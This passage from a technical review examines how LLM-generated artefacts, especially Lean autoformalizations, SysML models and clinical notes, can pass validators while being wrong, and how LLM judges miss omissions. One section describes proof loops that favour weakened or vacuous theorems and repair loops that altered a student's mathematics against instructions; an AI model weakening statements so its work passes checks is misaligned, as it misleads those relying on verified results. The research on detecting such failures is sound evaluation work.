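A team should therefore measure the validity of unconstrained drafts first. If nearly all of them pass, a retry loop for the rest adds few model calls and doesn't restrict what the model can write. If many are malformed, constrained decoding is worth trying, but the team should compare the values as well as the validity with and without it. Schemas for constrained decoding should also include a fallback option, such as a unit called `other` with a text field, so that the model is not forced to choose a wrong value.

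### What a review of 34 studies found

The gap between form and meaning also appears in the wider literature. *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) reviews 34 peer-reviewed studies, published between 2022 and April 2026, in which language models wrote or repaired formal and semi-formal models of software. Twelve of the studies used iterative repair. Of all 34, sixteen reported strong or promising results, five reported weak ones, and the rest were in between.

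A recurring result was that the models produced text that tools could read but that often failed to capture the intended system. There were exceptions. In one study, none of GPT-4's first drafts compiled when it translated diagrams into Rebeca, a language for systems whose parts run at the same time. In another, GPT-4o usually produced a correct model of a blockchain contract within a few rounds.

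Some of the reviewed pipelines try to close the gap with a stronger validator. PAT-Agent, for instance, puts a model checker in the loop. Many of its first drafts compile but violate a requirement. The model checker returns a sequence of events that shows the violation, which gives the generator an error to repair that a compiler would not have reported.

Most of the studies in the review used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or GPT-4o, and only one used GPT-5. Newcomb and Ochoa expect that some weak results would improve with current models. Most test sets were also small and hand-picked, and several studies did little to evaluate meaning. A researcher can run a compiler on a thousand artefacts overnight, but checking their meaning usually requires an expert to read them one at a time. This is probably why studies usually measure validity, and as a result the published success rates mostly describe the part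 of the problem that is easier to solve.

Comparisons with blind resampling are also rare, and none of the five studies in the first table tested its error feedback against fresh attempts. Zhou and colleagues came closest by comparing their complete system with fresh attempts. On ComplexLP, 64 fresh attempts per problem included a correct answer for 64.9% of the problems. The complete system's outputs included one for 86.5%, with an average of 13.6 model calls. But that advantage comes from the search and the trained scorer as well as the error messages.

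Other researchers could fill both gaps for SysML v2 by building on published data. LaVoie and colleagues have released all 1,043 drafts from their experiment along with the checker's messages, and the benchmark they used includes a reference model for every description. Researchers could generate new drafts from the same prompts to measure what the messages contributed, and compare the 604 accepted models with the references to get a first estimate of the validity gap.

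## Audits of meaning: outputs that pass the validator and are still wrong

The validity gap is easiest to measure when the validator makes almost no mistakes. Lean, the proof checker in Deng and colleagues' experiment, comes close to this standard. It reduces every proof to elementary logical steps, which a small core program called the kernel verifies. *PROOFBRIDGE* (Jana, Kale and colleagues, 2025) cites this small, trusted core as a reason for strong confidence in the proofs Lean accepts.

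Lean's kernel checks only that a proof establishes its formal statement. A person or program first has to translate the theorem from English into Lean, which researchers call *autoformalization* when a program does it. Lean can't compare the translation with the English, so almost all the remaining errors are errors of meaning.

Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, show this with the extreme value theorem, which says that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. (A set of real numbers is compact if it is closed and bounded.) Lean accepts all three of these translations as well-formed statements:

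| Translation, for a continuous function f | Assessment |
|---|---|
| In every non-empty compact set K there is a point x such that f(y) ≤ f(x) for all y in K | Faithful |
| The same, without "non-empty" | False, because an empty set contains no such point |
| For every y in a non-empty compact set K there is a point x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x) | True of any function at all, because x can be y itself |

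Nobody can prove the version without "non-empty", so a failed attempt would at least raise suspicion. The version that swaps "for every" and "there is" has a trivial proof, which Lean would accept.

### The zero matrix

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which every symbol looks right. In a textbook exercise, G is a matrix group, meaning a non-empty set of real n × n matrices that is closed under products and inverses. The task is to prove that G contains the identity matrix. The usual proof picks any matrix A in G. Its inverse A⁻¹ is also in G, and so is the product AA⁻¹, which is the identity.

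An AI agent's translation had these hypotheses:

- G is not empty.
- If A and B are in G, so is AB.
- If A is in G, so is A⁻¹.

Some matrices, called *singular*, have no inverse in ordinary mathematics, so a matrix group cannot contain them. But in Lean, the inverse function must return a matrix for every input matrix, so Mathlib, Lean's main library, defines the inverse of a singular matrix as the zero matrix.

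Let G be the set that contains only the zero matrix. G is not empty. It is closed under products because zero times zero is zero, and under inverses because Mathlib defines the inverse of the zero matrix as zero. G satisfies every hypothesis but does not contain the identity, so the translated theorem is false, although the textbook's theorem is true. The translation lacks the condition that every matrix in G is invertible, which a mathematician takes for granted in a matrix group.

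Lean has other conventions of this kind. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 = 0, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *FORMALRX*. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) mentions a function that returns the least element of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. A person who knows the mathematics but not the library could easily miss these conventions.

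### How many valid statements are wrong

Zhang and colleagues took 227 statements from four university textbooks on algebra, topology and analysis. An agent built on GPT-5.2 translated them into Lean. It could request a draft from a specialised translation model, look up definitions, and compile its translation to check for errors. It did not have to prove the statements, so each translation ended in `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

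Two LLM judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, graded each compiling statement from 0 to 10 for faithfulness. The judges accepted a statement if both gave it at least 9. Of the 227 statements, 198 (87.2%) compiled and they accepted 131 (57.7%).

Since one judge was the same model as the generator, its grades need an outside check. Three people reviewed all 67 compiled statements that the judges had rejected. The majority found 54 wrong and 13 faithful, although the reviewers often disagreed. An expert also checked 70 accepted statements and found 67 faithful. At that rate, about six of the 131 accepted statements were also wrong, bringing the total to about 60 of the 198 that compiled. The agent's validity gap was therefore about 26% of all statements.

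The judges also did well on 59 translations by another system, Aristotle, from the company Harmonic. Their verdicts, combined with the compiler's results, matched the human majority in 54 cases.

Seven other systems translated each statement in one attempt without tools. The share of their statements that compiled exceeded the share that the judges accepted by 1.3 to 21.2 percentage points, compared with 29.5 for the agent. A small gap can mean that few statements compiled. GPT-5.2 on its own had a gap of only 4 points, but just 54 of its statements compiled. Goedel-Prover, a model that specialises in proofs, did much worse, with the judges accepting only 14 of its 47 compiling statements.

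### What compiler feedback adds

To find out what each tool contributed, Zhang and colleagues ran the agent with all eight combinations of the three tools.

| Other tools | Compiled, no feedback | Accepted, no feedback | Compiled, with feedback | Accepted, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.8% | 19.8% | 89.4% | 55.9% |
| Drafting model | 28.6% | 24.7% | 91.2% | 53.7% |
| Search | 48.0% | 35.2% | 83.3% | 58.1% |
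| Both | 53.3% | 37.0% | 87.2% | 57.7% |

On average, compiler feedback raised the share of valid statements by 49.3 percentage points and the share of accepted ones by 27.2, so the validity gap measured by the judges grew by 22.1 points. Some of the judges' rejections were mistakes. If the proportion of mistaken rejections was the same as in the human review, the gap actually grew by about 18 points.

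Feedback led to many more correct statements, but also to many more that compile and are wrong. The wrong ones make up almost half of the increase in compiling statements, so the compiler's results alone would overstate the improvement. The experiment doesn't compare feedback with blind resampling, so extra attempts may explain part of both increases.

When the agent already had compiler feedback, adding search lowered the share of valid statements by 5.1 points but shrank the measured gap by 8.1 points. The share of accepted statements rose by 3.1 points, which could be due to chance. The gap probably shrank because search gives the generator the definition of a name, whereas a compiler error shows only that the name doesn't fit.

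### Longer runs, worse statements

When the agent had compiler feedback, its longer runs ended in faithful statements much less often than its shorter ones. The table combines the four versions that had this feedback. A step is one action by the agent, such as writing a draft or compiling it.

| Steps in the run | Runs | Accepted as faithful |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 199 | 82.9% |
| 3–5 | 199 | 68.3% |
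| 6–9 | 180 | 62.8% |
| 10–12 | 92 | 50.0% |
| 13–18 | 81 | 42.0% |
| 19–24 | 157 | 11.5% |

The steep drop at the end is partly due to how the runs stopped. A run normally stopped at the first draft that compiled, or after 24 steps. In 111 of the 908 runs, the final statement did not compile, and nearly all of these are probably in the last row. Without them, the judges accepted 18 of about 46 statements, or 39%, which is close to the rate in the row above. Among statements that compile, acceptance therefore seems to fall from above 80% to about 40%.

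Task difficulty alone could explain this, even if the repairs do no damage. As in the 2,000-task example, the statements that take the most attempts are also the most likely to be wrong.

Repair can also change the meaning of an output. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates each step of a student's proof into Lean. Experts judged 18 of 1,038 translations of correct steps to be unfaithful, compared with 22 of 117 translations of incorrect steps. In 12 cases, the student had made a small slip, such as leaving out a transpose and so multiplying matrices whose dimensions don't match. The translation could not compile with the slip, so the repair loop corrected the student's mathematics, although the model had been prompted to preserve the student's meaning even when it was wrong.

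In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, adding feedback alone moved 90 statements from unaccepted to accepted and only eight from accepted to unaccepted. Feedback therefore seldom ruined a good translation. More often, it may have turned a draft that did not compile into one that compiled with the wrong meaning. To separate this effect from task difficulty, someone would have to judge whether earlier drafts were closer to the English than later ones. Zhang and colleagues have published the logs needed for this.

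The agent was instructed to check faithfulness before finishing, but the program ended the run as soon as a draft compiled. In the meantime, it might help to give the generator one more step after a draft compiles to compare the statement with the English.

### When most rejections are mistakes

GPT-5.2 is no longer a strong model. In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues gave the same statements to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, with one attempt each and no tools. The share of translations that compiled was 94.3% for GPT-6 Astra and 96.0% for Claude Opus 5.5, both higher than the old agent's rate with all its tools. GPT-5.2, now the only judge, accepted 83.3% of the statements for each model and rejected 54 compiling translations across both models.

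Only four of the 54 rejections (7%) turned out to be translation errors, although reading these results like the earlier ones would suggest a validity gap of 11 to 13 points. Claude Opus 5.5, which could run Lean, reviewed each rejection first, followed by GPT-6.1 Sol. They attributed 32 rejections to errors by the judge, 11 to defects in the textbook statements, and seven to either the judge or the statements.

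In this review, Claude Opus 5.5 checked some of its own translations, and the procedure missed about one in six errors on statements with human labels. But some of the evidence doesn't depend on the reviewers. In ten cases, GPT-5.2 had accepted one model's translation and rejected a nearly identical one from the other model. Lean proved nine of these pairs equivalent. In one pair, the translations were identical word for word, yet GPT-5.2 had scored one 10 and the other 2.

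The arithmetic of rare errors explains most of the change. Let e be the share of compiling statements that are wrong. As in the retry calculations, f and m are the rates of false rejection and false acceptance, now for the judge. The judge rejects a wrong statement with probability 1 − m, so its correct rejections make up e(1 − m) of all statements. Its mistaken rejections make up (1 − e)f. The share of rejections that are real errors is therefore

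e(1 − m) / [e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f]

Suppose a judge with f = m = 10% checks 1,000 statements. If 300 are wrong, it rejects 270 of them and 70 of the 700 correct ones, so 79% of the statements it rejects are wrong. If only ten are wrong, it rejects nine of them and 99 of the 990 correct ones, so only 8% of the statements it rejects are wrong, even though f and m haven't changed. At these rates, most rejections are mistakes once fewer than 10% of the statements are wrong.

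Sending the judge's objections back to a strong generator would therefore mostly prompt it to change correct statements. Before using a judge this way, a team should have people check a sample of the judge's rejections.

Asking GPT-5.2 again did not help much. After five more calls per statement, 37 of the 50 mistaken rejections remained, and the majority verdict accepted two of the four real errors. Zhang and colleagues also added the relevant Mathlib definitions to the judge's prompt. Of 16 previously rejected statements that people considered faithful, the judge accepted the same eight with and without the definitions.

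Some disagreements had no clear right answer. At least nine of the 227 statements are false in the textbooks themselves, for instance because the author forgot to exclude an empty space. In three such cases, Claude Opus 5.5 added the missing condition and GPT-6 Astra translated the statement literally. GPT-5.2 accepted the literal versions and rejected the repaired ones, but in a fourth case it did the reverse. A team has to decide whether it wants literal or repaired translations before it can measure faithfulness on such statements.

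The low error count covers only rejected translations. Nobody reviewed the ones that GPT-5.2 accepted, and a strong model's mistakes may be harder to spot, as Iyengar found with programs that pass unit tests. The textbooks are public, so both models may also have seen them in training.

### Kinds of error that compile

Porto (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, encountered a series of these errors while building a system to check whether theorems are new. In the first run, all five output files were empty but still compiled. Porto then required at least one substantive declaration, and the generator defined "congruent number" as the word `True`. After a stricter prompt, it wrote a correct definition but no theorem. Other outputs had a `sorry` inside a supporting definition, or stated only one direction of an "if and only if" theorem. Each new rule stopped one kind of failure, but another kind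 still passed. Porto later read seven translations that had passed all the rules and found that four were faithful.

Contradictory hypotheses are harder to notice. Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, translated part of a large reference work on mathematical functions. One of their theorems made two assumptions about a function's zeros that could not both be true. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the theorem had a valid proof but applied to no actual case.

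Wang and colleagues sort translation errors into 28 types, after reading about 2,000 faulty translations. The main kinds fit into a shorter list:

| Kind of error | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Empty or placeholder content | "Congruent number" defined as `True` | Porto |
| Vacuous hypotheses | Two assumptions that contradict each other | Mei and Douglas |
| Condition that always holds | A condition on every loop in a region that never uses the loop | Zhang and colleagues |
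| Changed quantifiers | "For every y there is an x" in place of "there is an x for every y" | Mohammad and Sheikh |
| Dropped condition or claim | One direction of an "if and only if" theorem | Porto |
| Invented constraint | A theorem on series that covers only absolutely convergent ones | Zhang and colleagues |
| Library convention | The inverse of a singular matrix | Zhang and colleagues |

Dropping a condition (an omission) makes a theorem stronger than intended. The theorem may then be false, so a failed proof can reveal the error. Adding an invented constraint (a hallucination) makes the theorem weaker and usually easier to prove. Placeholders and contradictory hypotheses make the proof easier still.

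A loop that demands a finished proof therefore favours statements that claim too little. The instructions to the model in *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) forbid weakening a statement to get its proof through and tell the model to leave a hard proof open instead: "A faithful sorry is worth more than a dishonest theorem." A program can enforce part of this by locking the statement before the proof search begins.

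The series example also shows how easily an invented constraint can go unnoticed. Both judges and two of the three human reviewers accepted that translation, and only a later check with Lean revealed the error.

### Machines that could not work

Engineering models can also pass the validator and still be wrong. In LaVoie and colleagues' study, every SysML v2 model eventually passed the checker, but the checker tests only whether a model follows the rules of the language, not whether it makes physical sense. *Automated Semantic Fault Localization in INCOSE SysML v2* (Al-Shami, Vepsäläinen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a part with an attribute called `totalMass` whose type is a force. The compiler accepts this, and it also accepts a model that connects a port that transmits torque to an electrical port.

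To study faults that a compiler misses, researchers wrote down rules for which kinds of ports can connect and which units suit which quantities. A program then broke these rules in working models and kept only the 1,402 faulty versions that still compiled. Two small language models, with 1.5 and 6.7 billion parameters, had to find and repair the faults.

| Model | As supplied | With the rules in the prompt | After fine-tuning |
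|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Coder 1.5B | 0.6% repaired | 1.9% repaired | 95.7% repaired |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 2.5% repaired | 0.3% repaired | 91.9% repaired |

Fine-tuning means further training on examples of the task, in this case faulty models with their corrections. The fine-tuned language models wrote out the whole corrected file. When they had to return only the changed lines, which an engineer can review more quickly, they still repaired over 91% of the faulty models. They also left correct models unchanged in at least 94% of cases.

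The contrast is probably smaller in practice. A repair counted only if it matched the original file exactly, apart from comments and layout, so a sensible alternative scored zero. This probably favored the fine-tuned models, which had learned what the expected answers look like. The same program planted the faults for training and for testing, and about 93% of them were mismatched connections, whereas engineers make more varied mistakes. Larger models might also make better use of rules in a prompt.

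Detecting these faults may not require a language model. If the rules list which ports are compatible, an ordinary program can look up both ends of every connection and reject the incompatible ones, which makes the rules part of the validator. This check still can't detect a connection that is physically possible but nobody asked for.

### Translating back into English

An English statement and its Lean translation are hard to compare directly, so several systems use *back-translation*. One model translates the Lean back into English without seeing the original, and another compares the two English versions.

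Back-translation works for errors that are visible in the Lean text, such as a missing condition, but it is weaker when the formal symbols have an unusual meaning. A model that translates the matrix example back will probably write "if A is in G, so is its inverse", which is almost exactly what the textbook says. Wang and colleagues warn that errors can disappear in back-translation this way. Back-translation did not detect the error in Mei and Douglas's theorem with contradictory hypotheses, and the judge called the statement faithful.

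*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) adds a third translation. A model turns the English version back into a formal statement, and a solver tests whether the two formal statements are equivalent. If they differ, the system identifies which translation went wrong and repeats only that one. The comparison no longer relies on a model, but a misreading that occurs in both formal statements still passes.

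Mei and Douglas combine a direct judge and back-translation with two mechanical checks. The numerical check evaluates both sides of an equation at sample points, which exposes a wrong sign but can miss an error that matters only at a few isolated points. The vacuity check replaces the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless one and runs the proof again. If the proof still works, it never depended on the conclusion, and the hypotheses probably contradict each other.

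They tested this combination on three collections with known labels. Each cell gives the share of accepted statements that were wrong, then the share of correct statements that the method rejected.

| Method | Mathematical functions | Statements from Zhang and colleagues | ProofNet (undergraduate mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All checks combined | 4.8% / 45.1% | 1.9% / 38.4% | 9.2% / 14.7% |
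| GPT-5.5 as judge | 15.7% / 17.6% | 4.4% / 11.4% | 14.8% / 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | 31.0% / 12.1% | 9.2% / 3.3% | 21.4% / 0.6% |
| LeanScorer, a judge that grades each part | 10.8% / 54.4% | 4.0% / 31.4% | 12.6% / 27.6% |

The combination let the fewest errors through, but it rejected up to 45% of the correct statements. It rejects a statement if any one check flags it, so the false alarms add up. Mei and Douglas chose this strictness on purpose, which makes sense for a library that other people will build on, as long as experts have time to review the rejected statements.

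The prompt for a judge can also be more specific. To catch omissions, *AIProver* (2026) has its model go through the English clause by clause and find the part of the Lean statement that expresses each clause. The model then goes through the Lean statement to look for constraints that are not in the English. Separate experiments with planted omissions test how well judges notice them.

### Proving that two statements agree

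If an expert has already written a correct Lean version, a program can try to prove that the expert's version and the new statement imply each other. The proof must use the statement it starts from. Otherwise the test would pass any two provable theorems, even unrelated ones, because in formal logic they imply each other. Zhang and colleagues make the related point that equivalence supports a claim of faithfulness but does not fully establish it.

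In *SHADOWBENCH*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) split the expert's version into several smaller theorems, which they call shadows. The theorem "if A, then B and C" has the shadows "if A, then B" and "if A, then C". The translation must imply every shadow, and the shadows together must imply the translation. A translation that leaves out C fails to imply the second shadow. If a translation claims too much, the shadows together fail to imply it.

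The best system on 178 problems at postgraduate and research level was Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 and a set of Lean tools. It had to write both the statement and the proof. Its output compiled for 61.8% of the problems but passed the shadow tests for only 11.2%, so more than four in five of its compiling theorems failed the tests. This gap is far larger than in Zhang and colleagues' tests of newer models, partly because these problems are harder and most have several conclusions.

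The shadow tests agreed with experts on 98.8% of outputs, an older equivalence test, BEq+, on 80.6%, and the compiler on only 17.8%. Most outputs must therefore have compiled but been wrong. A program that rejected every output would have agreed with the experts at least 82% of the time, more often than BEq+ did.

Writing the shadows takes about ten minutes per problem when a language model drafts them, which is little work for a benchmark that many teams will use. The method doesn't help someone who is translating a theorem for the first time, because it requires the correct Lean version to start from.

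Mohammad and Sheikh avoid this requirement. A language model reads the English and writes *probes*, short statements that should or should not follow from the theorem. Lean then tests whether the same holds for the translation. For example, if the English theorem covers only closed intervals, a probe can apply the claim to a function on an open interval where it fails. They planted errors in correct translations and compared methods at a false-alarm rate of about 3%.

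| Method | Planted errors detected |
|---|---|
| Lean's type check | 11.4% |
| Attempt to prove the statement | 41.2% |
| Back-translation | 58.9% |
| LLM judge | 63.3% |
| Probes | 89.6% |

The ranking is plausible, but the exact figures need some caution. Fixed rules produced the planted errors, and the probes targeted the same four kinds of error. The paper's abstract also gives 41.2% for type checking, which contradicts its results table.

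### Feedback about meaning

A failed probe can serve as error feedback, and unlike a compiler message, it concerns what the statement means. Mohammad and Sheikh used their probes this way with a translation model that got 19.4% of its statements wrong. Generating several candidates and keeping the one with the best probe results reduced the error rate to about 14%. Showing the model a failed probe when no candidate was good enough reduced it to 10.3% with only four candidates, so the feedback seems to have helped beyond the effect of extra attempts.

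Jana and colleagues also check meaning during correction. Their system repairs a translation when Lean rejects it or when it fails a test of equivalence. They fine-tuned a small model and gave it similar theorems as examples. The share of competition problems with at least one valid translation in 32 attempts was only 1.6 percentage points higher than with the original model, but the share with at least one equivalent translation was 31.1 points higher. The training, examples and repairs all changed together, so the result doesn't show how much the equivalence test contributed.

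Wang and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters to write such feedback. The model takes the English and the Lean statement, names the type of error, marks the faulty passage and proposes a correction. Its corrections were right 73% of the time on a test set of planted errors. A loop that applied them automatically would leave or introduce an error in about a quarter of those cases, and Lean would accept many of the results.

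## Planted-omission experiments: how well automated checkers notice missing content

Wrong content leaves something to inspect, but missing content does not. Suppose Maria Keller tells a doctor that penicillin once gave her a rash, and the generator turns the transcript of the consultation into this record:

```json
{
  "patient": "Maria Keller",
  "complaint": "sore throat for five days",
  "medication": "ibuprofen 400 mg",
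  "allergies": []
}
```

A validator can require only what its specification lists, and as with Keller's wheelchair request, the schema has to leave the allergy field optional. Comparing each value with the transcript doesn't catch a missing allergy either, because an empty list has no values to compare. An empty list can also mean either that the patient has no allergies or that nobody wrote them down.

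The same difficulty affects the forms that LLM judges fill in. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) had judges copy out the faulty excerpt for each hallucination they reported. The form had no such field for omissions, because an omission leaves no excerpt to copy.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a logical argument for why omissions are harder to find than wrong entries. A reviewer who can ask an infallible expert whether any given item belongs on a list can find every wrong entry by asking about each one. To rule out omissions, the reviewer would have to ask about every possible item that is not on the list, including those that never came to mind. Knowing the correct length of the list makes it easier to detect an omission. If the reviewer knows that Keller has two allergies and the record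 contains one, the reviewer can tell that something is missing, but not what.

This limits what a human or machine reviewer can guarantee, but a reviewer may still notice many omissions in practice. To measure how many, researchers remove something from a complete text and see whether the checker detects the omission.

### Deleted lines

In the easiest version of these experiments, the checker sees both the original text and the shortened copy. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *AbsenceBench*, deleted about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and code changes, then gave 14 models both versions and asked them to list the missing lines. They scored the models by F1, which combines the share of deleted lines a model found with the share of its reported lines that were really missing.

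The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, averaged 71.2%. It scored 95.4% on number sequences but only 30.9% on code changes, where no model scored above 40%. Models also scored lower when fewer lines were missing, which is discouraging for checking records that lack a single item. Part of this drop comes from how the score is calculated, since one false report lowers it more when there are few real omissions to find.

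Three of the models also looked for inserted lines. They scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code changes. But the inserted lines came from the Harry Potter books and stand out in a poem, and even more in a code change, so this comparison exaggerates how much easier it is to notice inserted lines than missing ones.

*The Text Uncanny Valley* (Tong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) made the comparison between detecting insertions and omissions fairer by inserting invented contract clauses, code and maths problems that resembled the surrounding text. It tested the newer models GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 3.0 Flash. All three found nearly every insertion in code changes, but their scores on omissions remained well short of perfect. Reasoning helped GPT-5.2 find omissions in contracts but did not reliably help Gemini.

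Fu and colleagues suspect that language models miss omissions because of attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on other parts of its input. A gap is not part of the input, so the model has nothing to attend to. When the researchers put a marker reading "missing line" at each gap, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 66.9% to 83.3%, and two weaker models gained 17 and 22 points. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the markers also reveal how many lines are missing and where, which would make the task easier for almost any reader.

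Fu and colleagues point out that an ordinary file-comparison program solves the whole benchmark exactly. A team that has both versions in the same form should use such a program. A language model is needed only when the source and the artefact express the same content differently, as in a transcript and a record.

### Reviewers that add too much

Chen and colleagues planted errors in answer keys. Each task had 15 words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter", and the key listed the words that satisfied it. They added two wrong words to some copies of the keys, removed two right ones from others, and left the rest unchanged. GPT-5.1 received the words, the rule and the key, and proposed corrections.

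| Planted error | Found by GPT-5.1 | Same kind of correction proposed for correct keys |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong word added | 94% | 64% |
| Right word removed | 64% | 54% |

GPT-5.1 found 64% of the planted omissions, but it also proposed additions to 54% of the keys that needed none. The difference is about 9 points, compared with 30 points for wrong words, and could be due to chance. Subtracting the rates is rather harsh, because a detection had to name the planted error while any needless correction counted as a false alarm. It is equally harsh on both kinds of error, so the comparison between them still holds.

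In a similar test with lists of synonyms, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model recovered 37.5% of the missing words, while a 7-billion-parameter one recovered 10%. The larger model also proposed an average of 5.5 additions to each list that was already correct. Some of these were probably good synonyms that the reference dictionary lacked, but the detection rate alone would have made the model look much better than it was. Any test of omission checking therefore needs complete examples as well as incomplete ones.

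### Five hundred notes with one error each

The largest of these experiments on semantic omissions, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), used clinical notes of the kind that AI scribes draft from recorded consultations. The notes had headings but were mostly free text, with no database fields, so the results apply to a record like Keller's only by analogy. Fox, Markham and colleagues carried out the study at Composo, a company that builds commercial evaluation tools, and they designed one of the methods they recommend. They have released the prompts and the benchmark judgements.

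The researchers first needed notes that were known to be complete. They could not use clinicians' own reference notes, because all 98 that they audited differed materially from the transcript. So they extracted a list of facts from each transcript, repaired the notes against it, and made 500 pairs of a complete note and a copy with one planted error. The copy lacked a fact in 298 pairs and had an added or altered fact in the other 202. Removing a fact was hard because about a third of the facts in the notes appeared more than once, and 44% of the attempts to remove every trace of a fact failed the checks.

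Fox and colleagues tested eight LLM judge designs, one for each combination of three choices. Some judges checked only whether the transcript supported the note, while others also checked whether anything important was missing. Each judge gave either a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and judged each note either once or eight times.

Each score below is the share of pairs in which the judge rated the note with the omission worse than the complete version, counting a tie as half. Guessing would score 0.5.

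| Instruction | Answer | Calls | Added or altered facts | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check support | Yes or no | 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Check support | Yes or no | 8 | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| Check support | Score | 1 | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| Check support | Score | 8 | 0.94 | 0.58 |
| Check support and completeness | Yes or no | 1 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Check support and completeness | Yes or no | 8 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
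| Check support and completeness | Score | 1 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Check support and completeness | Score | 8 | 0.94 | 0.63 |

Across all eight designs, scores ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts and from 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. The first four rows are an unfair test of omissions because those judges weren't asked to look for them. The last four rows are more informative, because those judges were explicitly told to look for missing content and still did only slightly better than chance.

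In practice, a judge has no complete version of the note to compare with. The best design in the table flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the complete ones, a difference that could be noise. The yes-or-no judges with the completeness instruction flagged 40–42% of the notes with an omission and 32% of the complete ones, so about a third of complete notes would be sent to a reviewer.

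A Gemini model showed the same pattern, scoring 0.95–0.96 on added or altered facts and 0.55–0.68 on omissions. Neither rewording the prompt nor optimising it automatically produced a usable detector. Some of the weakness comes from the main judge's settings, which turned reasoning off and kept answers short. On a subset of the pairs, reasoning raised one judge's score on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67. Physicians in an earlier study missed omissions about as often as other errors, so the gap may be specific to language models.

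### List the facts, then check each one

"Is anything missing?" gives a judge nothing to look up, but "Does the record mention the penicillin allergy?" does. Fox and colleagues therefore turned the first question into many of the second kind:

1. A model reads the transcript, without seeing the note, and lists the clinically important facts, about 39 per consultation.
2. A second pass removes duplicates and facts that the transcript doesn't support, and grades how serious it would be to lose each remaining one.
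3. A model decides for every fact whether the note contains it fully, partly or not at all.
4. Another pass looks again at the facts that seem to be absent.
5. The program flags the note if a critical fact is absent, and names the fact.

The second version puts the same procedure into a single prompt written by an optimisation program. The model lists the facts and checks them while reasoning, then scores the note, and any score below 10 counts as a flag.

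| | Pipeline | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission that it flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Complete notes that it flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Notes with a critical omission that it flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Cost | $0.45 per note | $0.046 per call |
| Content of a flag | The missing fact, its severity and a quote | A score |

The single prompt's rates are for the majority verdict of three runs, so its cost advantage is smaller than the table suggests.

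With both versions, a flag is much stronger evidence of an omission than a pass is of a complete note. Suppose 300 of 1,000 notes have an omission. At these rates, the pipeline flags 93 notes, 74 of them correctly. Of the 907 notes that pass, 226 have an omission, so a pass lowers the risk only from 30% to 25%. A pass from the single prompt lowers it to 22%.

Giving a judge a list of facts helps less than requiring a verdict on each one. When Fox and colleagues gave a plain judge the pipeline's list but still asked for one overall score, its result on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.63. A simpler version of the pipeline, which had to give a verdict on every fact, reached 0.79 on the same pairs. The way a program combines the verdicts also affects how many omissions it catches. One missing fact among 38 barely changes an average, and complete notes averaged 95.3% coverage against 92.9% for notes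 with an omission. At a false-alarm rate of 2.1%, a threshold on the average caught 7.6% of omissions, while flagging any note with a critical fact absent caught 20.6%.

The pipeline searches for omissions in much the same way as the researchers created them, even using the same model to extract the facts, so its results may partly reflect that similarity. However, a separate recipe, with its own prompts and another model to extract the facts, discriminated as well as the pipeline, which suggests that the method itself helps. A physician also sided with the pipeline in all ten cases where it disagreed with the best plain judge. The physician didn't know which judgment came from which judge, but is an author of the study.

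On 261 real notes from three commercial scribes, the pipeline flagged 51.7% of those with a confirmed omission and 22.4% of the others. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, respectively. Some of the flagged notes without a confirmed omission may contain omissions that the earlier review overlooked. After the researchers reset the single prompt's threshold on these notes, it flagged 32.2% of those with a confirmed omission and 5.2% of the others. *One note in three* (2026), the companion study that collected the notes, therefore recommends resetting thresholds for each deployment.

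The pipeline was also weak on added and altered facts. It scored 0.66 on these errors because an invented fact doesn't remove any listed fact, while the single prompt scored 0.98. A team that uses the pipeline needs a separate check for hallucinations.

### Present, but in the wrong place

When a fact is missing from the section where it belongs but appears elsewhere in the note, both versions usually miss the omission. For example, the allergy section might not mention penicillin while the treatment plan says "avoiding penicillin because of previous rash". The pipeline flagged none of the 57 notes of this kind, and the single prompt flagged four.

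When a fact is deleted from one part of a prose note but still appears in another, it is debatable whether this counts as an omission, since a careful reader would still find the fact. In a structured record it clearly does, because prescribing software that reads only the `allergies` field will miss a remark in the treatment plan. In 55 of the 61 such pairs that Fox and colleagues built, the surviving mention was under a different heading. They suggest checking coverage section by section but have not tested it. This is easier in a structured record, because the check can look for the fact in the `allergies` field rather than anywhere in the record.

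An older study suggests that models also need such precise questions to check content that is present. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review protocol*, Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to check a table of information that a researcher had extracted from ten documents. They had planted wrong dates and stray sentences, and swapped the contents of two columns and of several rows. The model found 2 of the 39 errors. It missed every swap and cited page numbers to support the misplaced entries.

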